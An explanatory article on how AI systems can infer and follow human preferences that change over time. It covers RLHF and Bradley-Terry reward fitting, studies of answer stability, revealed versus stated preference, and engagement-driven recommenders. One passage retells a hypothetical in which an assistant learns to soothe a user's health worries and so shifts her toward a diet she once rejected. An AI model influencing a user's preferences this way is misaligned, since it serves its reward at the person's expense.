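# How AI systems can follow a person's preferences as they emerge and change

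## What does an AI track when it tracks what someone wants?

An AI assistant that acts for someone, such as by ordering their groceries or answering their mail, works from an estimate of what that person wants, usually based on what they said or chose earlier. Keeping that estimate accurate while the person's wishes are still forming or changing is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act in line with human preferences and values.

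*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case that illustrates most of the difficulty. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. She gave the first instruction to guard against something like the second. Which one the assistant should follow is a hard question about authority, but the answer depends on the plainer question of what the assistant can infer about Alice from her second message, since she may have changed her mind or may just have had a bad day.

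### Principals and preferences

Alice is the assistant's principal, the person on whose behalf an AI system acts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, uses the word more broadly to cover everyone whose instructions the model should give weight to, including businesses that build products on Claude. The narrower sense is enough for Alice and her assistant.

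A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another, whether or not they express it or act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) stresses that a preference is subjective and comparative. The fact that salad is better for Alice isn't a preference of hers, because a preference is subjective. Her craving for a burger isn't one either, because it doesn't compare the burger with anything, and she can have the craving and still rank the salad higher.

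Nobody can observe a ranking directly, so an assistant has to go by evidence. Finding out someone's preferences, whether by asking, offering choices or watching, is called elicitation. A stated preference is what a person says they want, and a revealed preference is what their choices suggest they want. Neither is fully reliable. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people don't always answer honestly, that the wording of a question can sway them, and that they choose with limited time and knowledge. A request to an AI assistant can also be both kinds of evidence at once. When Alice types a request for a burger, she is stating a preference, and since the assistant may carry it out, she is also making a choice. Survey answers are similarly ambiguous, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because a researcher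 can treat them as reports of a person's mental states or as behaviour.

An emergent preference is one that a person discovers or strengthens after the AI has begun to act for them. Suppose an assistant looking for a healthy dinner orders Alice an Ethiopian lentil stew she has never tried, and within a month she asks for it every week. No record from before the first order could have contained that preference. Franklin and colleagues argue that preferences and behaviour influence each other, and that people often do something first and come to like it afterwards. If so, an assistant that arranges much of what Alice does will partly shape what she likes, even if no one intends it to.

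### Learning a score from comparisons

The standard way to teach an AI system what people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its modern form owes much to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on tasks for which a good measure of success was hard to define, such as a backflip. They showed people two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. People could also call it a tie or give up on the comparison, and the researchers discarded the pairs people gave up on. They used the answers to fit a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes and stands in for what a person wants, while training the program to score well on it.

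Developers of chatbots follow the same recipe with pieces of text in place of clips. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset in which someone asks two models who the president of South Africa is. One names Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the person prefers that answer. Developers use comparisons like this to train a reward model, often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. They then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point, because a chatbot trained too hard on an imperfect score ends up exploiting the score's mistakes.

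Getting from comparisons to scores takes a rule that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, from 1952. If option A has the score r_A and option B the score r_B, the probability that the person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. With a difference of 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 gives 0.73. A difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95, so each further point adds less. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. If Alice picks salad over a burger 73 times in 100, the best-fitting difference between their scores is about 1. In general, if she picks one option over another a share p of the time, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

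Only the differences between scores carry information. As Liu and colleagues note, adding ten to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A high score for salad therefore means that Alice ranks it above the other options, but she may dislike all the options, including salad.

The formula also includes randomness. A person whose scores never change will still sometimes pick the lower-scoring option, 27 times in 100 when the gap is 1. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. The method therefore treats conflicting answers as noise and has no term for a change in the person's preferences.

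Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behaviour, instead of their answers, to work out which reward function would make their actions sensible. It has to assume that the person acts rationally, perhaps with some random error.

### One score for a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues observe that, in practice, alignment techniques model human preferences with a single, static reward function. This is partly because of how researchers collect the data. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes applied work that relies on snapshots of people's preferences, and warns that a single session may miss how those preferences shift. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalising the system to one user doesn't remove the assumption that preferences are static, because the assistant then treats its current guess about that user as the target. A snapshot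 can mislead even on the day it is taken. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons, so one person can have both an appetite tonight and a commitment of many years, and a single reading may capture only the appetite.

A numerical example shows the effect of the assumption. Suppose a person compares A and B 100 times in January and picks A 80 times, then makes another 100 comparisons in June and picks B 80 times. January alone gives a gap of 1.39 in favour of A, and June alone gives the same gap in favour of B. Pooling the two months gives A 100 wins out of 200 and a fitted gap of zero, which would describe someone with no preference, even though this person had a clear preference in both months.

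The fitted model shows indifference only because the two months have equal amounts of data. Say the January log holds 300 comparisons and the June log 100. A now wins 260 out of 400, or 65%, and the model favours A by 0.62. That is the opposite of the person's preference in June, and it happens only because January supplied more data. An assistant that has served someone for years will usually have this problem, because it has far more old data than recent data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when data from many raters is pooled, the result depends partly on how the researchers sampled the comparisons, and isn't a neutral "human preference". This also applies to pooling one rater's comparisons from many dates.

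Suppose there is a third option, C, that is the runner-up in both months. It loses to the month's favourite 60 to 40 and beats the month's least favourite about 73 to 27. If we pool equal numbers of answers from each month, C beats A about 56% of the time, and B equally often. C therefore gets the top score, and a system that maximises the score will serve C all year, even though it was never the person's favourite.

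Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain why. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's data, such as the month in this example. They prove that Bradley-Terry learning averages over hidden context by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) derives the same ranking for language-model training in the idealised case of unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely chosen score for every answer. The system in effect treats the person in January and the same person in June as two voters and follows their combined ranking. That might be a fair compromise for a system that can't know the date, but an assistant generally does know it.

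Fitting each month separately would fix the example and reveal the reversal. But it would show only that the answers reversed, which can happen for several reasons.

### Five histories behind the same two requests

Part of the trouble is that a fitted score reflects more than preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that reward learning also captures influences such as moods, passing appetites, beliefs and biases. Under a method that assumes people choose well, a weak chess player would even appear to be trying to lose. They therefore use "cognitive state" to mean everything internal that affects how a person judges an outcome at a given moment, and they treat the learned reward function as a description of that state. A standard system therefore tracks how someone judged the options in whatever state they were in when they answered.

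Suppose the record contains Alice's two requests, one in January for no fast food and one in June for fast food. At least five different histories could explain them, and each calls for a different response from the assistant.

Alice may have wanted an exception all along and only now mentioned it. In January she was thinking of ordinary weekdays and didn't think to mention her daughter's birthday. If so, her ranking hasn't changed, and the assistant's record of it was incomplete. People leave a lot of what they want unspoken. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a programmer who would rather the assistant not switch to another coding language, but who might not think to say so even when explaining what the work is for. When a wish like Alice's comes out late, the assistant should read the original instruction as if it had included the exception, and otherwise keep following it.

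Alice may instead have learned something about herself. She had never lived on a strict diet before January, and had no settled view about how much pleasure she would give up for how much health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes gaps of this kind. Sometimes a person has a complete ranking and can discover it by reflection or other means. In other cases, several rankings are possible and nothing has yet decided between them. Some authors argue that people construct their overall preferences at the moment someone asks. If they are right, Alice formed a preference rather than discovered one. Either way, her January answer was closer to a guess than a commitment. The assistant should treat her early answers as tentative and leave her room to try things.

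Alice's preference has really changed only if she meant what she said in January and now ranks things differently. Preference drift is the general term for change in a person's preferences over time, whether gradual or sudden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces such changes to beliefs, values and tastes. Alice may believe that her test results came back clean, she may have decided that eating with her colleagues matters more to her than her cholesterol, or she may have stopped liking salad. Her January wish is then a superseded preference, meaning that a later one has replaced it, and the AI should no longer include it in its estimate of what she wants now. If the change rests on a belief, the AI can also check whether that belief is true. If Alice misread her test results, pointing that out might bring the old preference back.

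Alice's preferences may also not have changed. Perhaps she was tired and the two options were close that evening, and on another night she would have picked the salad. Response instability means that a person gives different answers to the same question at different times, for whatever reason, and random variation is one such reason. One odd order is weak evidence of a change, because even a fixed gap of 1 produces 27 reversals in every 100 choices. The assistant should change little, ask again if the stakes justify it, and average over many answers, which is the right treatment for random variation even though it spoiled the January and June data.

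Preferences can also form under pressure from haste, strong emotion, other people's demands or a lack of options. Alice might order the burger at the end of a double shift when nothing else is open, or after her friends have spent an evening making fun of her salads. The assistant itself can influence what she wants. Carroll and colleagues continue their story with an assistant that has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content, but with a diet that the earlier Alice might have found horrifying. To decide whether a system has influenced someone, the researchers compare how the person's reward function develops with how it would have developed had the system done nothing. Influence in that sense includes good teaching as well as manipulation. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people have preferences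 about how their own preferences form, which help to separate the two. Before recording a wish like this as Alice's new preference, an assistant should look into how it came about and, where it can, ask again once the pressure has passed. If its own conduct may have produced the wish, her satisfaction is poor evidence that it has served her well.

Pressure and influence can also contribute to any of the other histories. An evening of teasing might lead Alice to order one burger she regrets, or it might help her realize that she never cared much about the diet. A wish that began that way can last for years. The order log would look the same on the first night in both cases, because it records dishes and dates but not reasons.

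## How much do people's preferences change, and how much of it is noise?

The more often people contradict themselves without having changed their minds, the less Alice's assistant should infer from one odd order. Researchers have measured how often this happens by asking the same people the same question several times.

### Choosing between the same two patients

The most detailed measurements come from two overlapping research teams, which both asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, who differed in features such as the years of life they stood to gain and the years they had spent waiting. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features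 reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them. The team ran two experiments and analysed 19 people in one and 52 in the other.

The main measure was response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match the answer they gave most often. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable. Stability was about 99% on easy pairs, where nearly all participants agreed, and 86 to 88% on the three pairs that divided participants in the larger experiment. Only 5 of the 52 people answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

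*Moral Change or Noise?* used a similar design with more people. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart. Each session included the six repeated pairs of patients twice. In the easiest pair, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each. People departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on pairs with more trade-offs.

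On the hardest pairs, the average participant departed from their usual answer 20% of the time, which is more than half as often as someone answering by coin toss would. A coin-tosser would still, by luck, give one answer more often than the other, and the measure would count that as their usual answer. Over the six to ten answers that these participants gave to each pair, a coin-tosser would appear to depart from it only 34 to 38% of the time.

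Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people answer the same question differently. In the larger experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Answers that differed from a person's usual choice also took longer. On one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer.

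A better predictor of instability was how similarly the participant valued the two patients. Both teams used Bradley-Terry models to estimate how much each person cared about each feature, then calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. Answers were less stable when the gap was smaller. *Moral Change or Noise?* also found more instability among people who considered more features.

All of this fits a person whose preferences never change. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a fixed gap of about 1.8 produces 86% stability all by itself. Some participants may also have been indifferent, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, and a person who thinks two patients equally deserving can pick a different one each time without any change of view. (The patients, of course, would not be indifferent.)

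### Looking for movement behind the answers

Repeated questions show that people waver, but to find out whether their way of deciding has changed, the researchers looked at all 60 answers in a session. In *Moral Change or Noise?* they fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session, had the models predict 10,000 random comparisons, and checked how often two sessions' models agreed. Two models will sometimes agree by chance, so model stability corrects for that:

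model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of comparisons and chance alone would give 50%, model stability is 0.6. Identical models score 1.

However, sixty answers don't determine a model precisely, so models fitted to two sessions would disagree somewhat even for someone perfectly consistent. To estimate how much, Boerstler and colleagues simulated a chooser who always follows the same list of rules, starting with giving the kidney to whoever has waited longer, and fitted models to its answers in the same way. In the larger experiment, the simulated chooser's models agreed 88.6% of the time, without correction for chance, and real people's agreed 79.6% of the time. More than half of the disagreement in the real data could therefore come from the fitting.

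The team takes the remaining nine points as evidence that people changed how they decided. That conclusion may be premature, because the simulated chooser never wavers and real people do. A person with fixed priorities who wavers on close calls would also score below 88.6%. A fairer comparison would use a simulated person with fixed priorities who wavers as often as the participants did.

Timing is better evidence of real change, because random wavering should reduce agreement by the same amount whether two sessions are two days apart or ten. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, agreement fell as the interval grew, although the correlation was only −0.12. In three of four tests on the least stable participants, a model trained on one session also made more mistakes the further ahead it predicted. So some people's priorities probably changed within two weeks, but the effect was small compared with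 the random wavering.

The researchers also tried to identify what kind of change each person was going through. They split participants at the median on both measures, which gave 147 people who were stable on both, 153 who were unstable on both, and two smaller mixed groups. For each session, they then measured how widely a person spread their attention over the eight features using entropy, which is 0 if the person considers only one feature and about 2.1 if they weigh all eight equally.

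Among people with stable answers, entropy tended to fall from session to session because they relied more and more on the feature they cared about most. That trend is hard to explain by chance. Another 55 people had unstable answers but stable models. Their entropy stayed high, which suggests that they weighed many features consistently and so faced many close decisions. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures also weighed many features, but their weights shifted between sessions. The researchers suggest that these people either treated each case separately or answered more randomly.

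The measure behind that last finding can't distinguish steady change in one direction from swings back and forth. It adds up the squared size of every change from one session to the next, so reversals add to the total instead of cancelling out.

Even the clear trend toward simpler decisions has two possible explanations. People may simplify because they are tired, and an AI system arguably shouldn't learn from that. But they may also simplify because they are working out what matters to them, in which case their later answers are the better guide. The choices look the same either way, and the researchers conclude that learning from them also requires some information about people's reasons.

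### Everyday preferences before and after an event

The kidney studies are about strangers and cover two weeks at most. An assistant deals more with food, work and free time, over months. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, collected such data to make a test of AI models more realistic. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and gathered 83,024 ratings. In every survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as for spicy food or competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, and listed and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether they had done it and rated the same six again.

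The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of 470 events that had taken place or were under way, 17.5% met this criterion (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9%). The ratings that moved shifted by an average of 3.64 points, roughly the distance from strong dislike to neutral.

The result depends heavily on the cut-off. With a cut-off of two points, 45.7% of events count, but with four points only 6.6% do. Participants had also chosen these preferences in advance as likely to be affected, so the rate would probably be lower for preferences in general. The sample is also unusual, since nearly all the participants were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

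A larger problem is that some ratings would have moved anyway. If events had no effect but each rating had a 13% chance of randomly jumping three points or more, about 18% of events would still pass the test, almost exactly what Li and colleagues found. Random jumps that large may well be less common than that, but the published figures don't show how common they are. One way to check is to look at events that people planned and then cancelled. If ratings moved just as much after those, the events weren't the cause. The team recorded cancellations but left them out of its estimate and doesn't report the comparison.

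Participants also predicted their own future ratings at every survey. If such predictions are accurate, an assistant could ask Alice in January whether she will still want the diet in March and rely on her answer. Li and colleagues cite earlier research that gives some reason for doubt. It describes projection bias, people's tendency to overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones. If this bias applies here, participants' predicted ratings should change less over time than their actual ratings. The paper proposes this test but doesn't report a result.

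### What clicks and purchases add

Surveys are small and depend on what people report about themselves. Records of behaviour are much larger and at first seem to show much more change.

In *MEMOIR*, Bae (2026) analysed Amazon reviews of electronics, clothing, shoes and jewellery by 99,355 people. Bae compared the mix of product categories each person reviewed in one month with the mix in the next, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average was 0.795, and 92.2% of the items in any month were new to the person. Bae concludes that changing preferences are the dominant pattern, since even the quarter of users who drifted least still drifted a good deal.

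But a shopper whose tastes never change can produce the same numbers. If someone likes five categories equally and reviews one item a month, the next month's item will come from a different category four times out of five. Each time, the two months have no overlap, so the measured change averages 0.8. The real data may be similar, because Bae included anyone with at least five reviews, and the average user's reviews covered 5.7 separate months. That would also explain why even the steadiest users appear to drift.

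The share of new items is no better as evidence of changing preferences. People who have just bought headphones don't usually need another pair, but the purchase hasn't changed which headphones they like. Bae's system divides each user's history into months to track change, and when Bae removed that division, the quality of its recommendations fell by only 1.6%. The drop would probably have been larger if preferences changed so much from month to month.

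Social media records give the opposite impression. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds a test for AI assistants from more than a million anonymised social media interactions over 30 days. Of the 1,554 cases of sustained interest in a topic that it traced, 77% were reinforced over time, 13% faded, 8% were newly emerging and 1% were short bursts.

These percentages aren't rates of change in individual people. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools about ten real users with similar interests and draws each artificial "user" from the pool, so an interest that appears to fade might only reflect fewer sampled clicks from one of them. The method also favours stability. The researchers included a long-term preference only if a lot of evidence supported it, and they treated isolated contradictions as noise. This is sensible for building a profile, but it removes much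 of the inconsistency that one would want to count. Skipped posts, which make up almost two thirds of the data, are particularly hard to interpret because, as Jiang and colleagues note, a person may skip a post out of dislike or because they are busy.

A change in what people buy shows a change in what they prefer only if the rest of the situation has stayed the same, because a purchase shows how someone ranked the options they had, given that day's prices and needs. If Alice orders soup in January and salad in July, she may have preferred soup in cold weather and salad in hot weather all year. A 1977 paper by George Stigler and Gary Becker, cited by Li and colleagues, goes further. It treats tastes as stable and explains apparent changes by the experience people build up with a product. On that view, someone who listens to more and more opera has become better at enjoying it, and their underlying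 tastes are the same as before. The distinction hardly matters for an assistant choosing tonight's music, because the person wants opera either way. It matters more when the assistant has to guess whether the old pattern will return once the season, the price or the need changes back.

### When the question shapes the answer

A person's answers can change because their preference changed or because the answers vary at random around a fixed preference. But if people construct their preferences when asked, there is often no fixed preference for the answers to vary around. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that how people are asked affects which preference they construct.

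The classic evidence is preference reversal, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated in experiments with gambles in 1971. Suppose one bet has a 90% chance of winning $10 and another has a 20% chance of winning $45, so both are worth $9 on average. Many people choose the likely win when asked which bet they would rather play. Many of the same people reverse that ranking when asked separately what each bet is worth to them, putting a higher price on the long shot. A common explanation is that people focus on the amount of money when they set a price and on the chance of winning when they choose.

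Unlike random variation, this problem doesn't average out. If Alice's assistant asked her to choose between the bets a hundred times, it would become very confident that she prefers the likely win, but if it asked her for prices instead, it would become equally confident of the opposite. An assistant that asked for ratings in January and offered choices in June could therefore record a change of mind when only its method had changed. The kidney studies avoided this by using the same kind of question throughout and shuffling the order of the patients and features.

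If preferences are partly constructed, some of the instability in those studies may come from people still forming their views. Most people have never had to decide who gets a kidney, so participants may have started without a settled view. *Moral Change or Noise?* raises this possibility for participants who kept weighing many features to the end. In that case, the right response would be to keep asking them and to align the system with the view they eventually reach.

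### Telling change from noise

The order of a person's answers can be a sign that their preference really changed. Suppose someone answers the same question ten times, choosing A five times and B five times. Response stability is 50% whatever the order, but five As followed by five Bs would occur less than 1% of the time if the order were random. This is why the link with elapsed time in the kidney data is better evidence of change than the overall rate of contradiction.

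How long a change lasts also matters, because a mood or a busy month can produce a run of similar choices. Someone with a fixed gap of 1 would pick their less preferred option three times in a row only about 2% of the time, but that assumes the three occasions are independent. Three burgers spread over two months are better evidence that Alice has moved on from her diet than three in one bad week, which are closer to a single observation. Bae notes that seasonal shoppers keep reversing direction as they alternate between summer and winter goods, and only a record of more than a year could show that they always return to their earlier preferences.

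The third kind of evidence is the reason a person gives. "My test results came back clean" suggests a change, while "I don't know, they both looked fine" suggests a close call. Reasons are useful when there is no series of answers to examine, but they aren't fully reliable. At the end of the study in *Moral Change or Noise?*, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them, and those with the most stable answers tended to credit more features than their choices seemed to depend on. An assistant can partly guard against this by checking whether a reason fits what the person does next. If Alice says she now orders burgers to eat with her colleagues, she should still choose salad when she eats alone.

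## When words and actions disagree, which shows what a person wants?

Suppose Alice says she orders burgers only when she eats with colleagues, and then orders one at home by herself. Her order conflicts with what she said, and her assistant has to decide how much weight to give each. Economists have traditionally inferred people's preferences from what they do, and most recommendation systems do the same.

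### Reading preferences from purchases

The economist Paul Samuelson started revealed preference theory in 1938. As Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Samuelson wanted to rid economics of preferences and utility because nobody could observe them. He replaced them with restrictions on choices, which anyone can check. The best known is the weak axiom. If someone picks one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they should never pick the other when they could afford the first.

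Say that in January a salad costs $2 and a burger $1 at Alice's canteen, and she buys four salads and two burgers in a week, for $10. Two salads and five burgers would have cost $9, so she could have had them and didn't. By June the prices have swapped. Alice now buys two salads and five burgers for $12, although her January basket would have cost only $8. Each basket has beaten the other when she could afford both, which violates the weak axiom. (She also bought more burgers after their price had doubled.)

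The violation shows that no single fixed ranking can explain Alice's choices in both weeks, but it doesn't show whether she was inconsistent or her tastes changed. Economists usually set aside the possibility that tastes changed. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* lists the idea that preferences rarely change as one of the discipline's working assumptions.

The theory is more useful when choices are consistent. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. A utility function scores options, much as a reward function does, and economists use it to predict choices they haven't observed.

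### What a choice leaves out

Amartya Sen criticised the theory of revealed preference in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) cites that paper in arguing that it may be impossible to infer what people want from what they do without controversial assumptions about how rational they are.

One of those assumptions concerns beliefs, because a choice depends on what a person thinks the options are as well as on how they rank them. Beck credits this argument to the philosophers Alexander Rosenberg and Daniel Hausman, and gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. Anyone who concluded from this that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful would predict Sam's later choices poorly.

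Knowing about a mistaken belief can also make a strange choice informative. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* gives the example of a person who has seen a coin come up heads six times in a row and asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, the same person asks for blueberries on heads and huckleberries on tails. If they believe that a run of one result makes the other more likely, they are choosing blueberries for the result they expect, so they must like blueberries better. Someone who didn't know about this belief might think the person had a peculiar taste for changes in coin flips. Asking is usually the easiest way to find out what someone believes, so even an assistant that infers preferences only from actions needs some words to interpret them.

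Manners also affect what people choose. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* retells Sen's case of a guest who is offered the last apple on the table and takes nothing, though the same guest might happily take an apple from a full bowl. Some preferences never lead to a choice. People prefer one season to another, as *Principle of Revealed Preference* points out, and they can say what they would do as emperor of Rome.

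Economists usually trust actions over words. People lose nothing by falsely saying they would pay extra for organic milk, but they give up money when they buy it. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* takes this view to its conclusion, treating five dollars spent on a shirt as showing that the buyer preferred the shirt to every other use of the money. Economists also have a practical reason to rely on choices, which make up most of their data. Beck accepts that equating preferences with choices saves a step of inference, but doubts that this is worth much if the predictions still depend on what people believe.

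The reply is reasonable for milk and shirts, but much weaker for a lot of what people do online, where actions, like words, take little effort. Watching one more short video takes a few seconds, and people often do it without deciding to.

### A user with two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl. In their model, the platform's goal is to make its users better off, but it can only observe how long they stay.

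The user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item (a post or a video, say), the impulsive self reacts first. If the item appealed to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Only otherwise does the reflective self get to decide whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four quantities describe what happens:

- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. The researchers call this "moreishness".
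- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more. After that, further items are worth nothing to it.
- W is what the user could have gained by doing something else for the length of one item.

A visit then has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. In the second, it has had enough, but the impulsive self carries on for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W. Adding the phases gives

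expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both numbers are zero.

When q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, the first phase lasts ten items and each adds a gain of 0.5, so the phase is worth 5 whatever p is. Only the second phase changes as the content gets more moreish.

| p | Items wanted | Extra items | Total | Net benefit |
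|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 if the user came | −4, so the user stays away |

The break-even point is p = 5/6, where five extra items cancel the whole gain. A platform that gradually raised p would see visits lengthen from 10 items to 15 and then drop to zero. Its data would seem to show progress until the user quit, even though each increase had made the user worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that, if only p varies, the value that produces the longest visits leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero.

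How far to trust the model depends on two assumptions. The first is that users know roughly what an average visit is worth to them and act on it. Someone who didn't would keep coming back at p = 0.9 and lose 4 each time, and the platform would never see the warning. The second is that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. Many people would agree about potato chips, but this is a judgement about which preferences should count, and data on visits couldn't confirm it.

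### Which behaviour is a poor guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content people use longest isn't the content that benefits them most, there are only two possible reasons: it may be more moreish, or it may hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The second can happen without involving the impulsive self. For example, with p = 0 and W = 1, content with q = 0.9 and v = 1.5 gives visits of 10 items and a net benefit of 5, while content with q = 0.95 and v = 1.2 gives visits of 20 items and a net benefit of 4. An assistant that needs twenty messages to book a flight would score well on engagement for the same reason.

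Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be better. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 reduces the net benefit in the table from 5 to 4, but it would be 9 if the same change also raised v from 1.5 to 2.

They therefore advise finding out what kind of content a platform has before trusting behaviour. Time spent is a good guide when none of the content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same to the user. A platform can check this by asking people how long they meant to stay. In the example with p = 0.8, they would say 10 items and the log would show 14. A small survey can also show whether people are more satisfied after longer visits. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

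Some behaviour also helps show what people want. If a platform suggests a break and many people leave then, they probably already wanted to go. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching. And because people's reflective preferences determine whether they open the app, longer visits combined with fewer visitors are a bad sign.

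Similarly, if Alice's assistant offers her a dessert at checkout every evening and she nearly always says yes, her answers show that she finds dessert hard to refuse. They show much less about whether she wants the offer. Better evidence would be whether she ever looks for dessert on her own or turns the suggestions off.

### Clicks against answers

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how far people's words and actions diverge on Twitter. For each of 806 users recruited in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted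 to see more tweets like each one.

People's behaviour clearly favoured the algorithm, since Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with it than with a feed that showed the newest tweets first. But when people were asked to rate the tweets, they scored the algorithm's only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets were also much angrier than the ones in the newest-first feed.

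These differences are small, and the overall one favours the algorithm. So the audit shows that clicks are less reliable evidence of what people want on some subjects than on others, not that they are useless. Kleinberg and colleagues would predict this if seeing some political anger makes people want more.

The researchers then re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it removed tweets by the other side, and less hostile almost entirely because it removed attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Following what people said they wanted could therefore show them more of what they already agreed with. Most of this problem went away when the researchers broke ties in favour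 of tweets without hostility toward the reader's opponents, but the users hadn't chosen that rule.

An earlier study of Facebook had found the reverse for groups defined by race or religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group, and ranking by stated preferences showed them less. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose. If so, asking them to reflect won't remove that preference. Milli and colleagues' participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the pool of only twenty tweets may have included few civil ones from the other side.

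In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) went further and changed what people saw. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to, and trained a separate model to predict each answer. They then had 6,488 new participants rate 42 articles, and recommended one more article to each. One group got the article they were predicted to actually want to read most, another got the one they were predicted to ideally want to read most, and a third got a random one. Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it.

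The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have recommended different articles. More people clicked to read the actual-preference articles (52%) than the ideal-preference articles (40%). People also enjoyed the actual-preference articles more, by 4.02 to 3.52 on a seven-point scale. But the ideal-preference articles scored higher on whether reading had made people better off (3.91 to 3.20) and whether their time had been well spent (4.26 to 3.87). People were also willing to pay slightly more for the ideal-preference service, $2.19 a month compared with $1.84.

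The researchers trained both models on what people said, so the experiment mostly compares two kinds of statement and doesn't show that words are a better guide than actions to what people want. The measures also favour the ideal-preference articles to some extent. Someone who would ideally read tips on personal finance is likely to say afterwards that the tips did them good, whether or not they save any money.

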